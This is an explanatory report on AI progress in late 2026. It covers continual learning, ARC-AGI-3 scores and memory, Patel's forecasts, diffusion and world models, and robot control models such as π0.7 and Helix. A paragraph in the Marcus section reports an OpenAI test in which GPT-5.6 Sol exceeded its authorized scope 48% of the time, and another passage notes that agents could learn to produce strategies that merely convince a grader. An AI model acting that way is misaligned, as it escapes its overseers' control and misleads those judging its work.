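Sutton's objection still applies once training ends. Developers choose the practice tasks, write the scoring rules and decide when learning stops. An agent deployed in a hospital meets situations its practice didn't cover, and nothing that happens there changes its weights. The developer would have to notice the problem, build practice for it and release another model. Whether this is enough depends on how many surprises a job contains and how much the agent's earlier practice helps with them.

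### Marcus on reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data but can fail badly on unusual ones. He wants systems that also use explicit symbols and rules, like those in computer programs and equations.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and saw strong vindication in how it worked. As it solved unfamiliar puzzles, Astra wrote a compact symbolic description of each one, including the positions of its parts and what each control did. Marcus thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to perform best where a program can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He was less confident about what it could and couldn't do because OpenAI had published little about how it works.

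Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work later supported part of this, since the models did better at coding than at work that needed judgment.

Some kinds of reliability are improving quickly, however. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their permitted scope when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after such an incident, so Astra's result shows that developers can reduce a failure they know about, but Marcus is mostly concerned about failures they haven't seen yet.

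Employers already check the work of unreliable people, and may do the same with agents. But an agent that makes rare, bizarre errors is harder to supervise than an employee who makes predictable mistakes more often, because the supervisor doesn't know where to look.

### Work that nobody can easily check

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and many important decisions don't produce one for a long time. A company may take years to learn whether it hired the right manager, and by then many other things will have affected the result. It also can't rerun the decision with 32 different managers and compare the outcomes.

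Patel discussed the same difficulty in mathematics with the educator Grant Sanderson in June 2026. A proof can be checked immediately, but it can take a century to learn whether a new concept was worth inventing. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that there was very little evidence that current systems could ask powerful questions or open profound new fields of mathematics.

Work that a program can't check is different from work that nobody can check soon. A client can judge an animation within minutes, even if no program can do so reliably. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index judge projects this way, and agents' rapid gains on it suggest that progress has spread beyond mathematics and code. Developers can learn from people's judgments of such work, although collecting them costs more than running an automated check.

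There is much less evidence about work with slow or ambiguous results, such as setting a company's strategy. The case for scale depends on skills from checkable tasks transferring to this kind of work. Some should, since a strategist also needs to find errors in a spreadsheet. But an agent could learn to produce strategies that convince a judge at the time of grading, which is a different skill from choosing strategies that work.

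### ARC-AGI-3 and the question of memory

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether an agent can learn during a task. It consists of two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions. The agent has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning.

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on how much of its reasoning it could keep. It scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a different setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. The standard run cost about $26,000 (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). AGI Society reports that Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

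Suppose a model works out on its twelfth move that blue tiles reverse the arrow keys. If the software then discards the model's reasoning, and the model didn't write the rule in its notes, the model has to discover it again. It can build on the discovery if the software keeps the reasoning.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when the company preserved the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarizes earlier work. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level.

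Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the difference between Astra's two scores to the test setup. That is correct as far as the difference goes, since the model was the same both times. But the model had improved too. Sol's score can't have been much above 33% before it tripled, and Astra scored 62.7% even without preserved reasoning. (The comparison assumes that the standard setup didn't change much between July and September.)

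The results show that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game and use them, provided the scaffold keeps what the model has worked out. Some apparent failures of reasoning were therefore failures of memory that ordinary software could fix. This is evidence against any claim that LLMs can only repeat their training data.

These results don't show continual learning. Preserved reasoning lets Astra retain a discovery for the rest of a game, but its weights don't change, so a fresh copy has to learn the same game from scratch. A game also gives quick, consistent feedback and has few facts to remember. An employee's knowledge of a company builds up over years, from events that often seemed unimportant when they happened, and may be far too large to fit in a context window or a useful summary.

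A perfect score also doesn't show that a system is generally capable, as the foundation warned. In its 2026 competition, Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a system that runs offline (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A system built for these puzzles can evidently do well without a frontier model like GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra reached 100%, again with a special setup, so the test can no longer separate the best models when they have such a setup.

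### Why Patel changed his mind

On November 13, 2026, Patel said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because of mathematics, and partly because of METR's findings at Anthropic.

In 2024 models could barely solve high school competition problems. By autumn 2026 they had solved a Millennium Prize problem and produced hundreds of other important results, without the abilities that Ord thought were missing. Patel concluded that persistence combined with knowledge of many neighboring fields could achieve much more than he had assumed.

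He then argued that AI research suits these strengths even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so proving many conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training method produces a better model, which they can learn by trying it. If the method works, they can use it even if nobody can explain why.

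Patel's example was the transformer, the design behind modern LLMs, which researchers published in 2017. Several of them had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to process long sequences efficiently. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. An AI system that reads every paper and tests thousands of combinations might find many such inventions.

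So Patel concluded that agents may be able to automate AI research before they can learn on the job. That research could then make so much progress in one year that AI would soon match the best experts in every field. Companies would not need human researchers to solve continual learning first.

The argument is weakest where checking a result takes a lot of computing. A computer can verify many proofs with little computing, but a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new method still works at full size, because a change that helps a small model can do nothing for a large one. This is why both Cotra and Tadepalli gave computing for experiments nearly as much weight as researchers' work. A method can also raise every benchmark score without improving the judgment that Epoch AI found lacking in agents, and the researchers, human or AI, would see only the scores.

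### What would separate the two views

Some impressive results would do little to settle the question because both sides already expect them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil expects full automation to take much longer, but he predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game store. An agent that could beat them all would therefore be consistent with both forecasts.

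Testing how well an agent learns on the job would be more informative. A company could use an agent for six months, then give the same new tasks to that agent and to a fresh copy of the same model with access to the company's files. If the experienced agent did far better and was still improving, notes and saved reasoning would be doing much of what Patel thought only continual learning could do. If its progress stopped after two weeks while a new employee's continued, his original objection would look right.

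Researchers could test whether skills transfer by tracking the same models on two kinds of work, one with automatic checks and one without. Epoch AI's staff tasks already include both. If models soon write good research plans as well as good code, with little extra training on planning, the case for scale will be much stronger. If only the code keeps improving, developers will need some way to train judgment other than more practice on code.

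For AI research, the most useful measurement would be the pace of progress while computing for experiments grows no faster than before. If progress compounds as better models become better researchers, the pace should rise well past twice the old rate. A return towards the old rate would suggest that ideas are getting harder to find or that experiments have become the bottleneck. Anthropic already has much of the data needed to distinguish these possibilities, but outsiders would need to see the measurements it removed from METR's assessment.

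## What do diffusion models and world models add?

LLMs output text, but a lot of paid work requires pictures, films or hand movements. Diffusion models, which turn noise into data step by step, can generate all three. World models predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions, and many of them use the same mathematics. A robot could practice in a world model without damaging real objects. Some researchers think AI can't reach human-level intelligence without a world model.

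### Predicting the noise

A digital picture is a long list of numbers. Diffusion training treats them all alike, so a single pixel is enough to show the arithmetic. (Most large models first compress a picture or video into a shorter list and add the noise to that.)

The training program draws a random number from a bell curve and mixes it with the pixel:

noisy value = *a* × data + *b* × noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

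Suppose the pixel is 0.8, the noise is −0.4, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.8. The noisy value is 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16. The network receives 0.16 and the noise level, and predicts the noise. If it predicts −0.3, the squared error is 0.01, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce it. The prediction also implies an estimate of the original pixel, (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

With only one pixel, the network could do little better than guess. It does well on real pictures because it uses all the pixels at once, and the sand around a pixel is good evidence of that pixel's color.

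### Flow matching

Many newer models use flow matching, a closely related method with simpler arithmetic. It mixes noise and data along a straight line:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) × noise + *t* × data

At *t* = 0 the value is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is clean data. The network learns the velocity, which is how fast the value changes as *t* increases. On a straight line, the velocity is data minus noise. For the same pixel, it is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. At *t* = 0.25, the network receives the mixed value, −0.1, along with *t*, and should output 1.2.

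To make a new picture, software starts from random noise and repeats one update, which Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, give as

next value = current value + step size × predicted velocity

A step of 0.25 from −0.1 at velocity 1.2 gives −0.1 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.2. Two more steps at the same velocity reach 0.5 and then 0.8, the original pixel value.

When the network generates a new picture, though, there is no original to move toward. Many different pictures could have produced the same noisy values, so the network's best output is the average velocity over all of them. Jumping to the end in one step would give a blurred average of those pictures. Smaller steps let the network recalculate the velocity as the picture takes shape.

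### Pictures and movements

Diffusion models are most useful commercially where the picture or video is itself the product, as in advertising. Software can keep part of a picture fixed and regenerate the rest, so a client who dislikes the sky can get a new one without changing the house. But a builder needs measurements, and a picture like the one in GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign doesn't contain them.

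For a robot, the data is a short sequence of positions, such as the angle of each joint over the next second. The model removes noise from the whole sequence at once, so the positions fit together and the arm moves smoothly.

Averaging different demonstrated movements can be dangerous for a robot. Suppose people have shown a robot how to steer around a chair, passing on the left (−1) half the time and on the right (+1) the other half. A network that learned only the average movement would output 0 and drive into the chair. A single large flow-matching step also ends at 0, because from a starting noise of 0.30 the average velocity is −0.30. In four steps of 0.25, an ideal network instead moves the value from 0.30 to 0.23, 0.18, 0.27 and finally 1.00. As the noise shrinks, the current value indicates more clearly which side to take, so the robot passes on the right. If it had started at −0.30,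 it would have passed on the left.

More sampling steps don't help when there is only one right answer. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained video models to predict how a hanging lamp swings during an earthquake. With one model, the squared error after one to three steps was roughly half to three-quarters of the error after four or more. The laws of physics determined the swing, so the average outcome was the best prediction.

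### How Genie works

An ordinary video generator produces a whole clip, so a viewer can't change what happens while watching it. An interactive world model takes the frames so far and the user's latest action, generates what comes next, adds it to the history and repeats. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 worked this way, one frame at a time, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. It could retain up to a minute of its own output, so a user who turned back within that time would see the same scene. But each frame depends on earlier ones, so small errors build up.

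Google announced Genie 4, the latest version of Genie, on October 27, 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*), and opened it to eligible subscribers on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Users can change the weather, move the camera or add characters while the simulation runs. Genie 4 also generates sound. It builds on Gemini Omni, Google's model for generating video and other media. For complicated requests, a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks the prompt into steps, monitors the scene and revises the steps if the user intervenes (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

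Gangwar reports that Genie 4's scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, whereas Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives a limit of "a few minutes" of interaction. These figures may measure different things, since a simulation can keep running after its scenes become inconsistent. According to the page, interactions among several independent agents remain an unsolved problem, and Genie 4 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. A delivery robot could therefore practice on simulated streets, but it couldn't rely on Genie 4 to learn a particular route.

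### Practice without a real environment

Google DeepMind (2024) described a shortage of varied training environments as a traditional bottleneck for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces. A world model can generate new environments from a sentence or a picture. In November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) put SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D games, into worlds that Genie 3 had just created. SIMA 2 could navigate them, follow instructions and take sensible actions toward its goals. In its wider training, SIMA 2 first learned from human demonstrations and then improved by trial and error, with feedback from a Gemini model.

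TechRepublic noted that Genie 3 wasn't given SIMA's goal and had to simulate the result of each action without it. This makes SIMA's practice in the simulation more trustworthy. In an early robotics experiment with Genie 4, however, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan and passed each step to Genie as a caption while the simulation ran. A world model that receives the caption "the robot picks up the pipette" may show the robot succeeding because the caption calls for it. This method is a promising way to produce examples of long tasks, but a poor test of whether a plan would work.

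### Comparing actions before moving

A robot can also use a world model to choose its next move. Suppose it has to slide a can to a mark on a table. The model predicts that a slow push will leave the can 20 cm short, a medium push will leave it 3 cm short, and a fast push will send it off the edge. The robot starts the medium push, then takes a new picture and compares its options again, so it can correct for a slightly wrong prediction.

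The predictions are good enough if they rank the actions correctly, even if they don't look realistic or aren't very accurate. If every predicted distance were 10% too long, the robot would probably still choose the medium push. If the world model predicted the same video for all three pushes, it would be useless for this decision, however realistic the video looked.

### Do video models learn physics?

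Several teams have tested whether video models respond correctly when physical conditions change. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the first frame of 100 scenes, with prompts that stated the gravity, friction and starting speed, then estimated these values from the motion in the 4,000 resulting videos. This method recovered gravity with an error of 3.6% for videos from a physics simulator, but for the generated videos the error ranged from 73.5% for the best model to 140.3% for the worst. In one video from the best model, MiniMax-H3, the prompt specified the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², but objects fell as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than Earth's.

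*PhysResponse* also includes a test similar to the robot's choice of push. In one scene, a book slides into a can at one of two speeds, and only the faster book tips the can onto a shelf. A model called PhysAlign left the can on the table at both speeds, even though the prompts described what should happen. Across 51 such pairs, the best model got both outcomes right in 42.1% of the cases that the evaluators' software could judge. When the prompts didn't describe the outcomes, no model exceeded 12%.

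Ordinary measures of video quality can miss these failures. A video that only repeated the first frame scored better than all ten models on three standard measures of similarity to the correct video. *PVBench* (2026) also found that six leading models generally scored lower on physics than on visual quality.

The starting noise can affect the physics in a generated video more than the prompt does. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prompted three older video models for different values of gravity, bounciness and other properties. In two of the models, whenever the motion was clear enough to measure, the value depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. One seed might always give weak gravity and another strong gravity, regardless of the prompt. Averaging over many seeds would hide this effect.

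The hanging-lamp experiment gives the strongest evidence on the other side. Li, Wang and colleagues trained six video models on 5,206 videos of lamps hanging from a shaking ceiling, using ordinary flow matching and no physics equations. None could produce a normal swing before this training, but all six reproduced resonance afterwards, in which shaking at the lamp's natural rhythm makes it swing much further.

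Five of the models also reproduced a subtler law, that a pendulum takes longer to complete a wider swing. A 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° one. Most swings in the training videos were small, and this effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement, so a model that copied typical swings would probably have missed it. The best model, Wan, also handled rods longer and shorter than any in training, and made a lamp in a real photograph swing at the right rhythm.

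The models needed two seconds of earlier motion to do this reliably. Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60°, Hunyuan left the lamp at that angle. The models also had more trouble with brief events. Wan learned to predict a block rocking on the floor, but its block lost only 31% as much rotational speed on impact as it should have.

Wan's success with lamps shows that predicting video can teach a model a physical law when the training videos show that law clearly. It doesn't show that Wan had already learned general mechanics from internet video, because the same version had a gravity error of 88.9% in *PhysResponse*. Li, Zhang and colleagues got a similar result by training a smaller Wan model on simulated collisions and falls. On types of interaction it hadn't seen, its error in speed fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%, and its error in gravity from 140% to between 40% and 69%. Even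 a gravity error of 40% is far too high for a robot that has to catch something.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks LLMs are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds world models. In July 2026 he was still arguing that LLMs are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

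LeCun's argument starts from planning, which requires an agent to foresee the results of its actions. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of the field, quotes him saying he can't imagine a real agent that doesn't. Text describes the world only secondhand. The overview gives the example of a language model trained on directions for New York taxi trips. The model could produce reasonable routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had learned the directions without learning a reliable map.

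LeCun also says that a four-year-old has taken in more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot has from text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, a commonly used rough figure, that comes to about 115 trillion bytes. GLM-5 was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which is about 114 trillion bytes at roughly four bytes per token. The child has therefore received about as much data as the model from vision alone, and more if the true rate is higher. But visual data is highly repetitive from one moment to the next, so the byte count overstates how much there is to learn from it.

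Finally, LeCun argues that models should predict an abstract representation rather than pixels. In a video of a car approaching a junction, the car's path matters, but a model that predicts pixels also has to account for the fluttering of each leaf, which is irrelevant and impossible to predict. An abstract representation is a list of numbers that can keep the car's position and leave out the leaves.

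### V-JEPA 2

Meta released V-JEPA 2, the best-known model of this kind, in June 2025. One network, the encoder, turns pieces of video into representations. The training program hides some pieces, and a second network, the predictor, estimates their representations from the visible ones:

error = |predicted representation − encoder's representation of the hidden piece|

The two networks could reduce the error to zero without learning anything useful by giving every video the same representation. To prevent this, a slowly changing copy of the encoder supplies the targets, and training doesn't adjust the copy directly.

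Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. It then trained a new predictor, which also takes the robot's actions as input, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The robot receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate. Software tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted representation is closest to the goal's. The robot performs the first action, looks again and repeats. Meta reported that robot arms in new surroundings picked up and placed objects successfully in 65% to 80% of attempts. Predicting representations instead of generating video also saved a lot of computing: each action took about 16 seconds to plan, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video.

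Esmati and colleagues found evidence against the idea that predicting pixels teaches a model less. They ran videos of physically possible and impossible events through three video diffusion models, then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier was right 81.27% of the time for a small version of Wan, compared with 71.36% for one version of V-JEPA 2. It did no better than chance when given only the compressed video that the diffusion models take as input, so the distinction must come from the models' own processing. The models may still not use this information well, since video models often generate motion that breaks physical laws.

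### The reply: combine them

Developers can combine language models with world models. In Genie 4, Gemini plans events and the world model shows them. SIMA 2 combines language, vision and action, and NVIDIA describes its Cosmos 3 models as "omnimodal" world models for robots and other machines. Even Meta's researchers connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. A picture can specify a simple goal, such as a cup on a plate, but following an instruction such as "put away anything that could spoil" takes knowledge that people mostly write down.

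These combinations are stronger evidence against the claim that LLMs are a dead end than against LeCun's argument about planning. If a robot succeeds because a V-JEPA-style predictor tests its actions, he can fairly say that the world model was essential. His case is much weaker if the robot succeeds with a model trained on text, video and movements together, without a separate predictor.

An agent doing screen work needs to predict what happens when it deletes a file or sends an invoice, and it can learn that from practice on real software without knowing how a can falls. LeCun could therefore be right about robots while LLM agents take over most office work. According to 蒋, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would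 produce general intelligence.

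## How are foundation models made to control robots and other devices?

A foundation model can send commands to equipment that already has software to control its movements, such as a laboratory instrument, or it can control the movements directly. Sending commands extends the work agents already do on computers. Controlling movements directly usually requires a vision-language-action model (VLA), a foundation model that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

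### Equipment that already takes commands

Laboratory instruments, 3D printers and heating systems often accept commands from other software. For example, a program can command a liquid-handling robot to move 50 microliters from one well of a plate to another. The manufacturer has already worked out how the arm moves and how the pipette draws up the liquid. An agent only has to write the command and read the result, so the scaffold can treat the instrument like any other tool.

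In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot in a system called Coscientist. They asked it to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. Coscientist looked up the conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program used the wrong name for a heater command, so Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected it. People still had to move the plates by hand.

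This approach works in places arranged to suit the machine. If a plate is crooked or still has its lid on, the machine may have no command that fixes it. A laboratory can buy another machine to remove lids, but much physical work happens in places not designed for machines, such as kitchens and building sites.

### From camera images to joint movements

A robot arm typically has six or seven joints, and each needs a new target position many times a second. A chatbot can pause before its next word, but the tutorial *From π0 to π0.7* points out that an arm has to keep moving smoothly while objects slip and new images arrive.

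Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has published detailed accounts of a series of VLAs. It introduced a prototype, π0, in October 2024. π0.5 followed in April 2025 and could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. The company trained a version of π0.6 with reinforcement learning in November 2025, and π0.7 combined the earlier advances in April 2026.

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a model with about 5 billion weights. It controls a robot in four steps.

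1. The robot supplies images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, and the positions of its joints. It can add up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart, as a short memory.
2. A vision-language model, which is an LLM that also takes in images, processes all this together with the instruction. This part has 4 billion weights and started as Google's Gemma 3. It supplies general knowledge, such as which object on a table a person would use to eat soup.
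3. A smaller network, the action expert, generates the next 50 movements together. It has 860 million weights and turns random noise into movements in five steps of flow matching.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, then switches to a new sequence based on newer images. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so they switch every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

The model works out each new sequence while the robot is still carrying out the last one, so the arm doesn't stop to wait.

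Training uses errors in the action expert's output to adjust only the action expert. The vision-language model learns about movement separately, by predicting movements as tokens, much as it learned to predict text. Physical Intelligence designed this method partly to preserve what the model had learned from the web.

### Fetching food from the microwave

Suppose someone tells a robot running π0.7 to put food on the table, and the food is in the microwave. A planning model with the same design as π0.7 takes the request and the camera images and outputs the first step in words, "push the open button on the microwave". A world model then generates pictures of what the cameras should show once the door is open. The pictures can specify details the words leave out, such as where the gripper should be. The software replaces the pictures whenever the step changes, or after four seconds.

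π0.7 receives the words, the generated pictures and the current images, and outputs its first 50 movements. In four seconds the robot carries out 200 movements, taken from about 8 to 13 successive sequences. Once the door is open, the planning model moves on to picking up the plate, then to carrying it to the dining table, and eventually to closing the microwave. If the plate slides when the gripper touches it, the next images show where it went and the next sequence can aim for the new position.

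Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement in which one model both chooses the robot's next step and controls its movements. Given "clean the bedroom", the model chooses a step such as "pick up the pillow", then turns that step into one second of joint movements.

The prompt for π0.7 also specifies a certain speed, a quality of 5 out of 5 and no mistakes. The model can follow these instructions because it learned from recordings with the same kinds of labels. Some of the recordings show clumsy or failed attempts, and without the labels the model would learn a mixture of good and bad technique. The labels let it learn from the bad attempts and still produce good technique on request.

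Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their demonstrations, and on all of them. Performance kept improving as they added worse demonstrations with labels, but could get worse when they left the labels out.

### Slow planning and fast control

*Helix*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, divides the work more sharply by speed. A vision-language model with 7 billion weights runs seven to nine times a second and condenses the scene and the instruction into a list of numbers. A second network, with 80 million weights, combines the latest list with fresh camera images and outputs 200 commands a second for the robot's arms, fingers, torso and head.

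The fast network therefore produces between 22 and 29 commands for every update from the slow model. If another robot is handing over a bag of cookies and the bag moves, the fast network can adjust the grip without waiting for the next update. But it has about 1% as many weights as the slow model and relies on that model to interpret the instruction. If the slow model picks out the wrong bag, the robot will probably grasp that bag, however well the fast network controls the grip.

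Helix controlled only the upper body. About a year later, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* added a third network, which sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. This network has just 10 million weights and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In a four-minute demonstration, a robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. One successful run shows that the robot can do the task, but not how often it fails.

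### The shortage of robot data

Language models started with an enormous supply of text. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and notes that robotics has no comparable public stock of data. Even a cooking video doesn't contain the joint angles a robot would need to make the same meal.

Developers get robot data from five main sources, and most combine several of them.

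| Source | What it supplies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Movements that suit the robot | Every hour takes a robot and a person |
| Simulation | Huge amounts of safe practice | Poor accuracy for impacts, cloth and soft objects |
| Video of people | Many different tasks and places | No robot movements and no forces |
| Other robots | Real movements and real contact | A different body may need a different technique |
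| Reinforcement learning on real robots | The robot's own successes and failures | Slow, and someone or something has to score each attempt |

**Teleoperation.** A person controls the robot at a distance while software records the images and movements. Figure collected about 500 hours this way for Helix. To collect a million hours in a year, 500 people would each have to operate a robot for 2,000 hours. If a person and a robot together cost $50 an hour, the total would be $50 million, which a large AI company could afford. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful, so a million useful hours would cost more.

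Varied robot data may be harder to collect than more hours of similar data. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of π0.7's robot data, the model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks than when they removed a random 20%. Five hundred people folding the same towels in one warehouse would therefore add less than their total hours suggest. However, π0.5 needed only about 100 different training environments to perform nearly as well as a model that had trained in the test environment itself.

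**Simulation.** Figure trained Helix 02's balance network entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and over 200,000 parallel simulated environments. Varying the simulations helped the network cope with differences between the simulator and a real robot. Simulators are less reliable for handling objects, so it is easier to teach a robot to walk in simulation than to fold laundry. The newsletter Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* describes GAUGE, which compared three physics simulators with measurements of real objects. The largest errors were in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of soft solids.

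Physical Intelligence's researchers argue that simulated data alone can't prepare a model for the real world, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Another option is to learn the simulator from video. *DreamDojo* presents a robot world model trained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video. With a learned simulator, developers don't have to write down the physics of cloth, but the simulator may get gravity and collisions wrong, as other video models do.

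**Video of people** is much easier to collect. CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes a system that can use almost any video of a person handling an object as training data. The difficulty is that human hands and robot grippers look and move differently.

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports a simple way to train robots on video of people. The company tracked people's hands in three dimensions and treated the hand positions like another robot's movements. In one task, recordings from robots showed how to put eggs in cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them by color. Adding human video roughly doubled the robots' average performance on this and three similar tasks. The benefit grew as the model's earlier robot training became more varied, so human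 video seems to supplement robot data more than replace it.

Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes robots that learned to navigate from human video alone and could then respond to commands such as "go to the fridge". Navigation is a favorable case for this approach because the model only has to output how fast to walk and turn, whereas to open the fridge it would also have to control the fingers.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model shows how much a robot can benefit from data collected on other machines. The company trained the model on about 400 hours of recordings from the kind of mobile robot used in the tests, plus data from other robots and the web. It then removed one source at a time from the training data.

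| Training data | Success at general tidying | Success at putting unfamiliar objects in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without the varied robots used to train π0 | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed robots in many other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference to general tidying but helped the robot identify unfamiliar objects. The data couldn't make up for a lack of experience handling things in different places.

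Reinforcement learning on a real robot is slow. GLM-5 made 32 attempts at each reasoning problem. For a robot, 32 attempts at a five-minute household task would take two hours and 40 minutes, plus the time needed to put everything back between attempts.

Recordings of one model's practice can serve as demonstrations for training another. Physical Intelligence trained separate versions of π0.6 by reinforcement learning to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes, then included recordings of their attempts in π0.7's training. According to the company's *π0.7* (2026), the single model matched the specialists' success rates and was sometimes faster.

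### Folding laundry with an unfamiliar robot

Skills would spread slowly if each new robot needed its own demonstrations. Physical Intelligence tested whether its model π0.7 could transfer laundry folding from one robot to another. The company had collected most of its folding demonstrations on a small, light robot with two arms. It then connected π0.7 to a pair of UR5e arms, which are heavier, longer industrial machines with less precise grippers. It had no recordings of these arms folding laundry.

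For comparison, ten people with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience tried the same task. They knew how to fold shirts with the small robot but had never done it with the UR5e.

| | Task progress | Shirts folded successfully |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |
| Experienced operators, first attempts | 90.9% | 80.6% |

Operators usually tilted the small robot's gripper to press the cloth against the table. Instead of copying this movement, π0.7 brought the UR5e's gripper straight down, which suited the larger arms. Generated pictures of each next stage also improved its folding.

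This is good evidence that a skill can transfer between robots with very different bodies. It doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as a person, because the people were controlling an awkward machine for the first time and would probably have improved with practice. At an 80% success rate, someone would also have to refold one shirt in five.

π0.7 can learn some new tasks from spoken or written coaching. When Physical Intelligence simply told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time. The company then trained the planning model on those instructions, and the robot could do the task without the coach, even though nobody had demonstrated the movements.

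The company searched its data for air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one and some material from a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as a new task in such a large collection. They report success rates of 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, and often above 90% for familiar ones.

Other companies now make broader claims. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) says the company's Dream-1 model can control two-armed robots without any data from them, as long as they have simple two-fingered grippers.

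### Dyna's scaling claim

In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) said it had found the first true scaling law in robotics based entirely on human data. The company says performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour of human video. Its model, DYNA-2, learned from more than a million hours of first-person video, or about 170 years of waking life. DYNA-2 builds on a video generator and predicts future images and movements, so it is closer to a world model than π0.7 is.

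Dyna trained versions on different amounts of video, then gave each of them further training with robot data. Topic Queue reports the company's combined scores on 14 tasks:

| Hours of human video | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

Each tenfold increase in hours of video added 11 percentage points to the score on average. If that continued, the 10 million hours Dyna hopes to reach would bring the score to about 64%, and passing 90% would take more than 2 billion hours. With more robot data or practice, the score might pass 90% much sooner, but relying on video alone looks expensive.

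The average also hides sudden changes on individual tasks. When tested on turning a key in a lockbox, DYNA-2 scored zero with up to 100,000 hours of video and 90% with a million hours. A factory owner couldn't have predicted from the smooth curve when that task would become possible. Many reports led with a rise from 20% to between 80% and 90%, but Topic Queue found that this applied to a single manufacturing task.

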